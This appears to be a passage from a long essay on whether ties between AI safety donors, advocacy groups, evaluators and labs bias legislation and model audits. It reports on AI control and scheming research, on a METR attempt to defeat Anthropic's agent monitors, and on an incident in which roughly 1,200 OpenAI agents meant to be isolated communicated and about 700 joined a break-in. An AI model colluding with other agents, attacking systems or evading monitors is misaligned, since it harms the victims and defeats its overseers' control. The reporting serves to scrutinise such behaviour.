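The last argument is that people who intend to give their profits away are not motivated by money. Jaan Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that well-known founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found other investors if he had refused. His giving grows with his wealth, and the world needs it most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should do best. He concedes that the plan works badly if AI advances so quickly that he cannot sell his shares in time. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, citing the risk of becoming biased in its favor as one of his reasons.

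How much a gift reduces the motive of personal gain depends on its size. A 10 percent rise in the share price would add $2 billion to a holding of $20 billion, about what each Anthropic founder had at the listing.

| Owner | Extra personal wealth | Extra money for charity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shareholder | $2 billion | none |
| Founder who keeps the pledge to give away 80 percent | $400 million | $1.6 billion |
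| Donor who has already given all the shares to a charity | none | $2 billion |

Unlike an ordinary investor, the donor in the last row has no prospect of getting richer. The founder's pledge reduces the personal gain by four-fifths, but the remaining $400 million would still tempt most people.

The donor still has an interest in the share price, because a higher price gives her more money for the work she believes in. That interest could even be stronger than greed, because a rich person has little personal use for another billion dollars but can always find another grant to make if she thinks her grants might help prevent a catastrophe. She may also find it easier to excuse acting on this interest, since the money is for a good cause.

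TNW raises the related concern that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for checking the labs just when checking them mattered more. That would be true if a serious accident frightened investors. But if the shares fell because AI turned out to be less capable than investors had hoped, there would be less to check, and Tallinn's plan would work as intended.

In July 2026, Berger debated Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, about how much charitable intent excuses. The debate, *What should we do about all this AI money?*, appeared in Asterisk, a magazine that Coefficient funds. Reich, who was on GiveWell's board when Open Philanthropy split from it, describes large-scale philanthropy as private wealth directed toward public influence, and says a democracy should scrutinize such power rather than be grateful for it. He thinks the danger grows when a donor tries to change public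 policy. Berger sees a large gift, much like a small one, as someone's attempt to act on their idea of a better world, and thinks Reich leaves too little room for individual freedom. He adds that philanthropy can help people whom markets and elections neglect, such as children who need a malaria vaccine.

I think Berger's argument is more convincing for malaria vaccines, and Reich's is more convincing for AI policy. A grant for vaccines gives people something they can use or refuse, while a grant to a think tank is meant to change rules that bind everyone, including people who disagree with the donor.

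Berger was answering the suspicion that Coefficient serves one lab when he said, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He told Smith that Coefficient did not have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. This is fair for an organization funded so far by Facebook money, but it is less certain to hold in the future. Smith calls Coefficient a favorite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new AI wealth, but Berger told Asterisk that he expects new donors to defer to organizations like his well under half the time.

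Donors' motives make little difference for the organizations that receive the money. Pollard found nonprofits preparing to expand in the hope of gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff. A research group that hires ten people on that expectation needs Anthropic's shares to hold their value, even if the donors give away all their money and ask for nothing in return.

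## Whether linked groups take the companies' side on legislation

If ties to the labs shape what safety groups recommend, the effect should show in the groups' positions on bills. Companies and advocates have set out many of their positions in letters and drafts, which show where a linked group agreed or disagreed with Anthropic and whether the disagreement mattered to the company.

### What agreement and disagreement can show

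A safety group that backs the same bill as Anthropic may be serving the company or may fear the same disasters. Public opposition to something Anthropic wants is more informative, because a group serving the company would seldom voice it.

Some made-up numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose an observer thinks a group is as likely to be serving a lab as to be independent. A group that serves the lab backs a bill the lab likes 90 percent of the time, and an independent group that fears AI backs it 80 percent of the time. If the group does back the bill, the chance that it serves the lab is

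*(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53*

so the observer has moved only from 50 to 53 percent. Now suppose the lab proposes a bill that many people who fear AI find too weak. If a group that serves the lab would attack it 10 percent of the time and an independent group 50 percent of the time, an attack lowers the chance from 50 to 17 percent.

A group's attack on a company is evidence of its independence only if the attack threatens something the company cares about, because a group that serves the company could safely make a harmless criticism. A campaign that turns Congress against a lab's preferred bill could do the lab great harm, whereas a complaint about the tone of a press release does it none.

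A company reveals little about its motives when it backs a rule it already follows, and more when it backs one its investors strongly oppose. But a costly rule can help a large company if it hurts smaller competitors more, so it also matters which developers a bill covers.

### Positions on six measures

The table's fourth column covers groups funded by linked donors, such as the Center for AI Safety, and groups that campaigned alongside them, such as Encode. Some of these allies have no documented tie to those donors.

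| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Groups funded by linked donors, and allies | Smaller developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (vetoed) | Would support it only if amended, then cautiously favorable | Opposed it and wanted federal rules | Sponsored it | Spared: it covered models costing over $100 million to train |
| SB 53, California, 2025 (law) | Endorsed it | Wanted federal or European commitments to count as compliance | Sponsored it | Mostly spared: the main duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue |
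| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 (law) | Objected to the fines, then welcomed the softened law | Preferred a national standard, then welcomed the softened law | Supported the stricter version | Spared: the stricter version covered only models costing over $100 million |
| Chip export controls | Keep them | Stopped supporting them | Mostly in favor | No new duties, and possibly more chips for American buyers |
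| Federal override of state AI law | Opposed a ten-year freeze, later drafted a partial override, now wants federal rules as a minimum | Federal rules in place of state ones | Only a narrow override, and only with strong federal rules | Little direct effect where state laws already exempt them |
| Federal frontier AI bills, late 2026 | First a draft with a high bar for blocking models, then a call for stronger powers | Federal testing with a broad override | Approved auditors and standards that regulators can update | Aimed at frontier developers, though audits could burden a new challenger |

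On most of these measures, the safety groups asked for more than Anthropic did, and Anthropic asked for more than OpenAI. If financial or personal ties to Anthropic had made the groups lenient, they would probably have asked for about as much as Anthropic did. The last column counts against the opposite charge, that the groups harmed small companies, because the state bills they supported largely exempted those companies.

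### What SB 1047 would have done

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take steps to prevent catastrophes. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the bill required a developer to write a safety plan before training began. The plan had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The developer also had to be able to shut the model down, assess its dangers before release and, from 2028, obtain a certificate from an outside auditor.

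A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen all this. The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones.

The bill's sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. They wanted a regulator with power to act before a disaster, which Anthropic opposed. Open Philanthropy had funded the center, and one of Open Philanthropy's senior grantmakers was on Anthropic's board until May 2024. If the funder's ties to Anthropic ever softened a grantee's demands, they would probably have done so here. Four well-known professors supported the sponsors in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which called the bill the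 "bare minimum" and pointed out that it did not require a licence.

### What Anthropic wanted changed

In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) said it wanted the state to require a published safety plan but not to decide what should be in it. A company would share liability for a catastrophe if weaknesses in its plan had contributed. Anthropic argued that a new state agency might require the wrong tests because nobody yet knew the best safety practices. Its own policy had taken months to write, and applying it to a single product launch had exposed many ambiguities.

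Liability gives a company some reason to be careful in advance, but it works badly for the largest disasters. A company can't pay out more than it is worth, so its owners lose no more in a disaster that costs $1 trillion than in one that just bankrupts the company. Anthropic's worry about bad rules was reasonable, but its remedy was weakest for the catastrophes it said it feared most.

The legislature accepted some of its requests in August.

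| Provision | Bill in June 2024 | Anthropic's request in July | Bill in late August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division | Creates it | Drop it | Dropped, with some powers moved to another agency |
| Enforcement before any harm | Penalties for violations | Only for missing or false safety plans and imminent catastrophic risks | Much narrower, but the attorney general could still seek court orders |
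| Companies that fine-tune, or further train, an existing large model | Covered above a set amount of computing | Covered above $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Covered above the same amount of computing, if it cost over $10 million |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Required | Drop them | Kept |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | Not extended as requested |
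| Whistleblower protections | Broad | Limit them mainly to problems with safety plans | Not narrowed as requested |

In a second letter, to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between the original and its own version. Critics in the effective altruism movement say Anthropic got nearly everything it asked for, and that the legislature refused only its request on the reporting deadline. The letter lists three requests that the legislature did not meet. But the critics are right that Anthropic won its most important requests, since the amended bill removed the proposed agency and much of the state's power to act early.

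Anthropic now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Unlike its July letter, which gave its position as "support if amended" in the heading, its August letter had no position in the heading. Critics say the governor's staff would therefore not have counted the August letter as support. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Dario Amodei gave his side in a long post on X in December 2026, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reproduces in full in Chinese. He believed that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral about it, and all of them detested it. So he spent hours a day for several weeks studying the bill, drafting alternatives and trying to soften the industry's opposition. One investor threatened him for not opposing it outright. He also read public choice economics,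 which includes work like Stigler's, to see whether the claims of regulatory capture made sense. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but that critics had no good grounds for applying the idea to AI rules as they did.

OpenAI opposed the bill, telling Wiener that the federal government should handle national security risks and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation (OpenAI, 2024). Wiener replied that the company had not criticized any of the bill's provisions, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

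### What the size thresholds did to small companies

The final text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. A company that fine-tuned one of these models became responsible for the result only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent over $10 million doing so. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* explained that the law would not have applied to other developers, apart from some whistleblower protections.

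The dollar limits would have mattered more as computing became cheaper. At $1 for every 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations would cost $100 million, and the smallest amount of fine-tuning that could qualify would cost $30 million. If the price fell by four-fifths, the same fine-tuning would cost $6 million. A start-up doing it would have been covered by the June version but not by the final one, because $6 million is below the final version's $10 million limit.

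Anthropic had asked for an even larger exemption. Its proposed 10 percent rule would have exempted companies that spent up to $100 million fine-tuning a model that cost $1 billion to train. Many of these companies would have been building on Meta's models, since Anthropic does not let outsiders download its own. A company trying to use the law against smaller competitors would be unlikely to ask for this exemption.

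Small companies could still have suffered indirectly. The original developer had to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm from modified versions of its model, including those made by companies below the fine-tuning threshold. Some developers might have stopped releasing models for others to download and modify, which would have hurt start-ups that rely on them. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. The Assembly committee thought the requirements were "not onerous" and noted that the duty to shut a model down applied only to copies the developer controlled.

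The thresholds also would not have exempted a new company that wanted to train a $100 million model, which would have had to meet the same requirements as OpenAI with less money. This is the best remaining argument that the bill favored established companies, but those companies did not seem to think it did. Most of them campaigned against it while safety advocates campaigned for it, whereas in Yandle's theory a regulation is supported by both its moral advocates and the businesses that would profit from it.

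### The state laws that passed

After the veto, Wiener wrote a milder bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Encode was again a sponsor. Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying it relied on disclosure and avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed Europe's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. An earlier version of SB 53 also required independent audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

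Amodei denies that Anthropic wanted a weak law. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduced, he told Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, that the company had argued for a stronger version and was "not the limiting factor". In December he added that the bill's author had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would be neutral. This is plausible given OpenAI's letter, but the negotiations were private.

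In New York, Anthropic publicly took a weaker position than the safety groups. Jack Clark warned in 2025 that the RAISE Act could endanger smaller companies by imposing multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations. Assembly member Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, correctly replied that it covered only developers spending over $100 million on computing for a model. Clark was trying to soften a safety bill with an argument that critics of safety rules often make.

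CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while more modest ones that followed industry practice had become law. Companies may therefore have had real influence, but mainly in limiting what the law required of them. This pattern also fits what most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared, which was that companies would push for weak rules or none.

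### Agreement on export controls

Anthropic, many safety groups and national security officials have all supported limits on selling advanced chips to China. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the Biden-era controls, but the administration rescinded them. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, said in an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner. The newspaper also found that Horizon's published profiles of two fellows mentioned their work on such controls, though a person close to Horizon said the fellows' views on the subject varied widely.

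This kind of agreement is the weakest evidence on whether linked groups take the companies' side, because people who fear a careless AI race and American companies that compete with Chinese labs would both want to slow China down.

OpenAI has the same Chinese competitors as Anthropic, but Mowshowitz notes that it has stopped supporting the controls. This suggests that commercial interest alone does not explain Anthropic's position, though the comparison is imperfect because OpenAI has different plans and partners abroad. Amodei also counts Anthropic's support for the controls, along with its refusal to sell to Chinese companies, among the decisions that have lost the company business.

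### What the leaked draft bill would have done

By 2026 the main argument had moved to Congress. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported that in June 2025 Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws and asked for federal transparency rules instead. A year later OpenAI and Anthropic both published federal plans. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized OpenAI's plan for describing how to override state law in far more detail than how to test models. Anthropic's plan, published eight days after OpenAI's, proposed testing modeled on aviation safety.

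Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had meanwhile released a 269-page draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called the draft the best federal framework yet, but thought the override made it, as written, worse than nothing. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version of it in July as the FRONTIER Act.

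On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to congressional offices. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, described its main provisions:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
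- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.
- Independent evaluators would register with the department and check the labs' models. The labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and the evaluators had to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.
- Federal law would replace state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child safety and civil rights laws alone.

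Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the override would have covered SB 53, the RAISE Act and a newer Illinois law, SB 315. Amodei has since said that Anthropic played a key part in passing the country's strongest AI law, in Illinois. If he meant SB 315, the company was offering to give up, within months, one of the main results of its own lobbying.

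Hashim found the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act on security and on the risks of AI that automates AI research. But the draft let evaluators certify themselves and never allowed the Commerce Department to set standards for them. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer labs the cheapest and least demanding audits. Cheap audits would do little to shut out new competitors, so this part of the draft looks more like protection for the labs from the government.

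### What Calvin objected to

Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He had two main legal objections. Under the draft, the court had to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public, but not how leaving it available might harm the public. The draft also prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. He therefore thought it would probably make it even harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

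The objection was damaging for Anthropic, which was days away from publicly filing for its stock market listing and relied on its reputation for safety. Hashim was just as critical. He writes for Transformer, which accused the company of putting its business interests ahead of safety. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, an Anthropic investor's philanthropy. This is strong evidence against the idea that the donors' ties keep their grantees quiet, at least for these critics.

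It is less direct evidence against the charge of favoring established companies, because that charge predicts support for stricter rules, which Calvin and Hashim wanted. But a power to block the most dangerous models would first affect the companies that build the most capable ones, including Anthropic, which had asked for the opposite.

### How Anthropic and Amodei replied

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the draft bill put the company's public proposals into legislative language and was shared with a few offices that had asked to see them in that form (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He pointed out that the damage thresholds came from California law, and promised to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz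 replied that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, and that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue in court later.

Calvin then published a wider list of nine complaints against Anthropic, including its spending on speeding up AI research, its weaker commitment to pause and the draft bill. Amodei replied to him. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei first listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, delaying a powerful model and filtering biological information. He then accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill and two other items better, defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility and called the rest ordinary business.

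Amodei's own list is relevant evidence, because a company that cared only about profit would probably have skipped some of the things on it. But Mowshowitz thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases. A company can also make real sacrifices for safety while still asking Congress for protection from its regulators.

In his December post, Amodei took responsibility for the draft. He said that Anthropic should not have made it look like a complete bill and that the draft's override of state law was too broad. He had not read it, because he did not regard it as a serious attempt to pass a law. This makes a deliberate plan by him less likely, but the congressional offices that received the draft had no reason to doubt that it represented the company's wishes.

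He also defended requiring regulators to go to court. He argued that an agency that can block models at will may never develop a disciplined procedure and may end up approving too much, while one that must justify its decisions to a judge has to work carefully. He said that people who train and release models see such effects more clearly. He accepted that the company was not impartial, but asked critics not to dismiss its views as self-interest.

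He may be right about how agencies behave. His argument would justify a fair hearing before a judge, but it does not explain why the draft directed the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model and not the harm from allowing it.

By then Anthropic had moved closer to its critics. On November 30, as Democrats prepared to take control of Congress, Amodei published five principles for legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He wants internal risk assessments, compulsory tests and audits, employee-level access for evaluators, a waiting period before AI helps build its successor, and the power to delay or block unsafe models. Federal law would mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a chilly reception outside the company.

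This is close to what some safety groups had asked for. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that a weak federal law should not override any state law on frontier AI, and that the government must approve any private auditors. Transformer reported that by early December, Trahan had also revised the FRONTIER Act to leave stronger state laws in place. Amodei says that he was already working on the new ideas when the draft leaked, so it is hard to know how much the criticism changed his position. Anthropic's commitment to the five principles will be tested if its investors object to a bill that contains them all.

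### What public positions leave out

Companies do much of their lobbying in private. Amodei says that most of Anthropic's work on legislation in 2025 and 2026 was done in private. One critic, citing unnamed sources, says that Clark privately urged Obernolte in December 2024 to override state AI laws, months before Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year freeze. Nobody has confirmed this, but a company's letters can't rule it out. Safety groups might also criticize a lab in public and reassure it in private, and their public statements wouldn't reveal it.

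Comparing each group's position with Anthropic's would not reveal selective funding either. If a donor funds eight groups that want compulsory audits and two that want a ban on training more powerful models, all ten may criticize Anthropic when they disagree with it, but legislators will still hear from four times as many well-funded groups supporting audits as supporting a ban.

The six measures also overlap, so they provide less evidence than six independent ones would. Wiener wrote both California bills, the second in response to the failure of the first, and Encode campaigned for both. The critics of the leaked draft read and quoted one another, so their attacks are not independent evidence. In the example with made-up numbers, a second independent attack would reduce the chance that a group serves the lab from 17 percent to about 4 percent, but an attack that repeats the first should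 hardly change it.

The clearest disagreements came from advocates and journalists, whose job is to take sides. Horizon takes no policy positions, and a research organization such as RAND can influence a law without endorsing a bill. The organizations that have shared a leader or trustee with Anthropic have taken few public positions for or against the company.

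## Whether evaluators funded by linked donors report against the companies

Anthropic's draft bill, Amodei's five principles and several safety groups' proposals all depend on outside evaluators to check the labs' claims about their models. If those evaluators are too lenient with the labs, even a strict law might change very little. Few organizations can do this work today, and three of the best known are METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research.

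### What the evaluators do and who pays them

METR measures what AI agents can do on their own, reviews the risk reports that labs write and investigates incidents. In 2023 it proposed that developers tie their safeguards to their models' measured abilities, and many labs later adopted such policies. It also advises the European AI Office under contract. In September 2026 its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on AI agent incidents.

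Redwood studies "AI control", or ways to stop an AI system from doing damage even if it is trying to. Apollo tests models for scheming, which means secretly working against their developers' aims. Labs include its assessments in the documents they publish with new models, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR's funding statement gives little support to Bass's (2026) claim that METR depends on Anthropic shares held by Good Ventures. METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies. The donors it names include the Audacious Project, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street and the British AI Security Institute. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is on the list, but the list does not rule them out because it ends with "many others". It also gives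 no amounts.

Other donors on the list have links to Anthropic that Bass could have mentioned. Eric Schmidt, who funds Schmidt Sciences with his wife, invested in Anthropic's first round, and Jane Street bought some of the Anthropic shares that FTX's managers sold in 2024. METR also receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's wealth. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records $548,000 from Tallinn in the fund's 2025 round, most of it as a matching pledge. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so a gift of that size would be less than 1 percent of its recent fundraising, and losing it would do METR little harm.

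METR no longer accepts donations from individual lab employees. In an earlier post, its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to such donations if the donors were not senior decision-makers and the donations made up less than half of its funding. But METR accepts grants from pooled funds, including Longview Philanthropy's, and the ban would arguably not apply if a lab employee gave to such a fund and its managers independently chose to support METR.

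Redwood is much closer to a linked donor. TNW found that Coefficient granted it $36,566,000 in November 2025 for work on AI control and on models that fake agreement with their training. However, Coefficient's money has so far come mainly from Facebook shares.

Apollo Research, which Open Philanthropy helped to start in 2023, differs from METR on whether evaluators should charge for their work. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid, as they are in more established industries. The labs are the obvious customers, so payment would make evaluators less dependent on a few rich donors and more dependent on the companies they test. Companies also pay their financial auditors, and this has sometimes gone badly. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned more from consulting for Enron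 than from checking its accounts.

All three evaluators use free access to the labs' models, which would otherwise be a large expense. They also compete with the labs for staff. Barnes previously worked at OpenAI, and Fabien Roger left Redwood for Anthropic. Barnes has said that the labs' fast-rising pay makes it harder for METR to recruit. Evaluators therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with possible future employers too, whoever funds them.

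### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic is the most useful test of whether donors' shares matter, because Anthropic is the lab those donors invested in. In March 2026 a METR researcher finished a three-week attempt to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and reported several new weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI doing AI research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how its models were being used, and METR thought the small sample and coarse questions made the results nearly worthless as evidence about overall risk.

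The next assessment, METR's study inside Anthropic, was much larger. It took the working time of two or three people for about eleven weeks, ending in late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and test scores. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

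METR's main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Progress on the index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without that help.

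The same day, METR published a second document, about Anthropic's public risk report from August. The report had said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and the company added that it might plausibly have passed two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was accurate, but it gave the impression that the speedup was further below two than Anthropic's private estimate.

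The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). On November 10, five days after METR's publications, Anthropic told investors in its amended listing documents that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen from current ones, so it did not concede METR's point.

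METR published all this two weeks before Anthropic's stock market listing, when an evaluator worried about the share price would have had the strongest reason to wait. But the main finding was not obviously bad for the shares. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) led with the doubled pace, which would frighten people worried about AI but might please investors. The May review and the finding that Anthropic had understated its progress are better evidence of independence, because both give readers reason to trust the company's reports less.

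### The investigation at OpenAI

METR researchers Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra investigated the Hugging Face break-in while working at OpenAI's offices, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt worked with them as a contractor. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. They spent six days on site over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI did not pay them but supplied free credits, of which they used about $400,000. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine. The scope excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's internal inquiry, and its plans to prevent a repeat.

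The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them later joined the attack. This was embarrassing for OpenAI, but it invited the investigators back twice after they questioned its data and pointed out gaps, and on the last visit it gave them fuller records. METR still warned that some of the relevant activity was missing, and that it had used often-unreliable AI agents to analyze most of the material.

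The result is weak evidence of whether Redwood's grant biases it toward Anthropic. Moskovitz has no known stake in OpenAI, and a skeptic could even argue that a report embarrassing OpenAI helps Anthropic, its main rival. A comparable test for Redwood would be an investigation of a serious failure at Anthropic.

Cotra had also made AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy before joining METR, and Greenblatt now appears on METR's staff list. The investigators therefore had closer ties to one another, and to Coefficient, than their affiliations alone would suggest. These ties cast little doubt on their findings about OpenAI, but they make Redwood's agreement with METR weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

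### Who controls what evaluators publish

Evaluators used to have almost no right to publish. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said its early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be called an audit. METR did the work under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the labs to act on the findings. By 2026 the terms were considerably better but varied by project.

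| Project | What the company could do | What the evaluators could do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | Approve any non-public information before it appeared | Publish a joint report and say whether important information was missing |
| METR's investigation at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Set the dates in scope and redact non-public information | Describe the scope and terms, and say whether important information was missing |
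| METR's review of Anthropic's report on misaligned AI, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Say that Anthropic had redacted nothing |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Require narrow redactions, but not veto a report | Disclose that redactions occurred and whether findings depended on them |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, announced November 2026 | Redact confidential information and ask for publication delays | Publish independently within an agreed scope |

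METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot in the first row. The October review was lighter and based only on Anthropic's internal risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that Anthropic could have blocked it, but that they changed none of their conclusions while the company was reviewing it. They expected different terms in future.

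Anthropic set out those terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), where it promised METR's team access like an employee's. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but it now agreed to have METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire work inside the company.

Anthropic's terms look somewhat stronger because they explicitly rule out a veto. OpenAI's right to ask for a delay could matter a great deal if a report were due just before a model's release or a vote in Congress. But OpenAI can only request a delay, not impose one, and it gave access to four groups, while Anthropic gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish.

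METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much even narrow redactions can remove. METR said it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible worry for anyone who fears an AI race, but a company would also give this reason to protect its trade secrets. METR published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are, but they have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

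Anthropic also says that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR owns no shares in Anthropic, but its operational independence is less clear, since it cannot study Anthropic's unreleased models without Anthropic's permission. Accenture, another of Anthropic's chosen evaluators, partners with Anthropic to help companies adopt Claude, which is a more direct commercial tie than any METR is known to have. OpenAI chose Goodfire, in which Anthropic invested in 2025, so an assessor partly owned by Anthropic will be examining Anthropic's main competitor.

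### The late disclosure about FrontierMath

Epoch AI's experience with OpenAI shows how a contract can damage trust even when the evaluator's results are sound. Epoch, a research group that has received large grants from Open Philanthropy, released a set of very difficult mathematics problems called FrontierMath in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved more than 25 percent of the problems, while earlier models had solved under 2 percent. Epoch first acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper at about the same time.

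More than 60 mathematicians had helped create the benchmark. Epoch had told some of them that a lab was paying, but it did so inconsistently and never named the lab. Several contributors later said they had not known that OpenAI would get special access, and most of those were unsure they would have taken part if they had known.

OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train its models on them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologized in January 2025. He said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch promised to disclose such arrangements earlier. It also prepared 50 more problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so that a model trained on the others would gain no direct advantage.

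In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and reported a score of about 10 percent, much lower than OpenAI's own. The gap did not prove that OpenAI had cheated, because the company had tested a different version, probably with more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. Still, Epoch published the lower score even though OpenAI had paid it. Epoch AI's *Our funding* now mentions the partnership with OpenAI and says that Epoch also receives money from large AI companies such as Google.

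### Whether critical findings show independence

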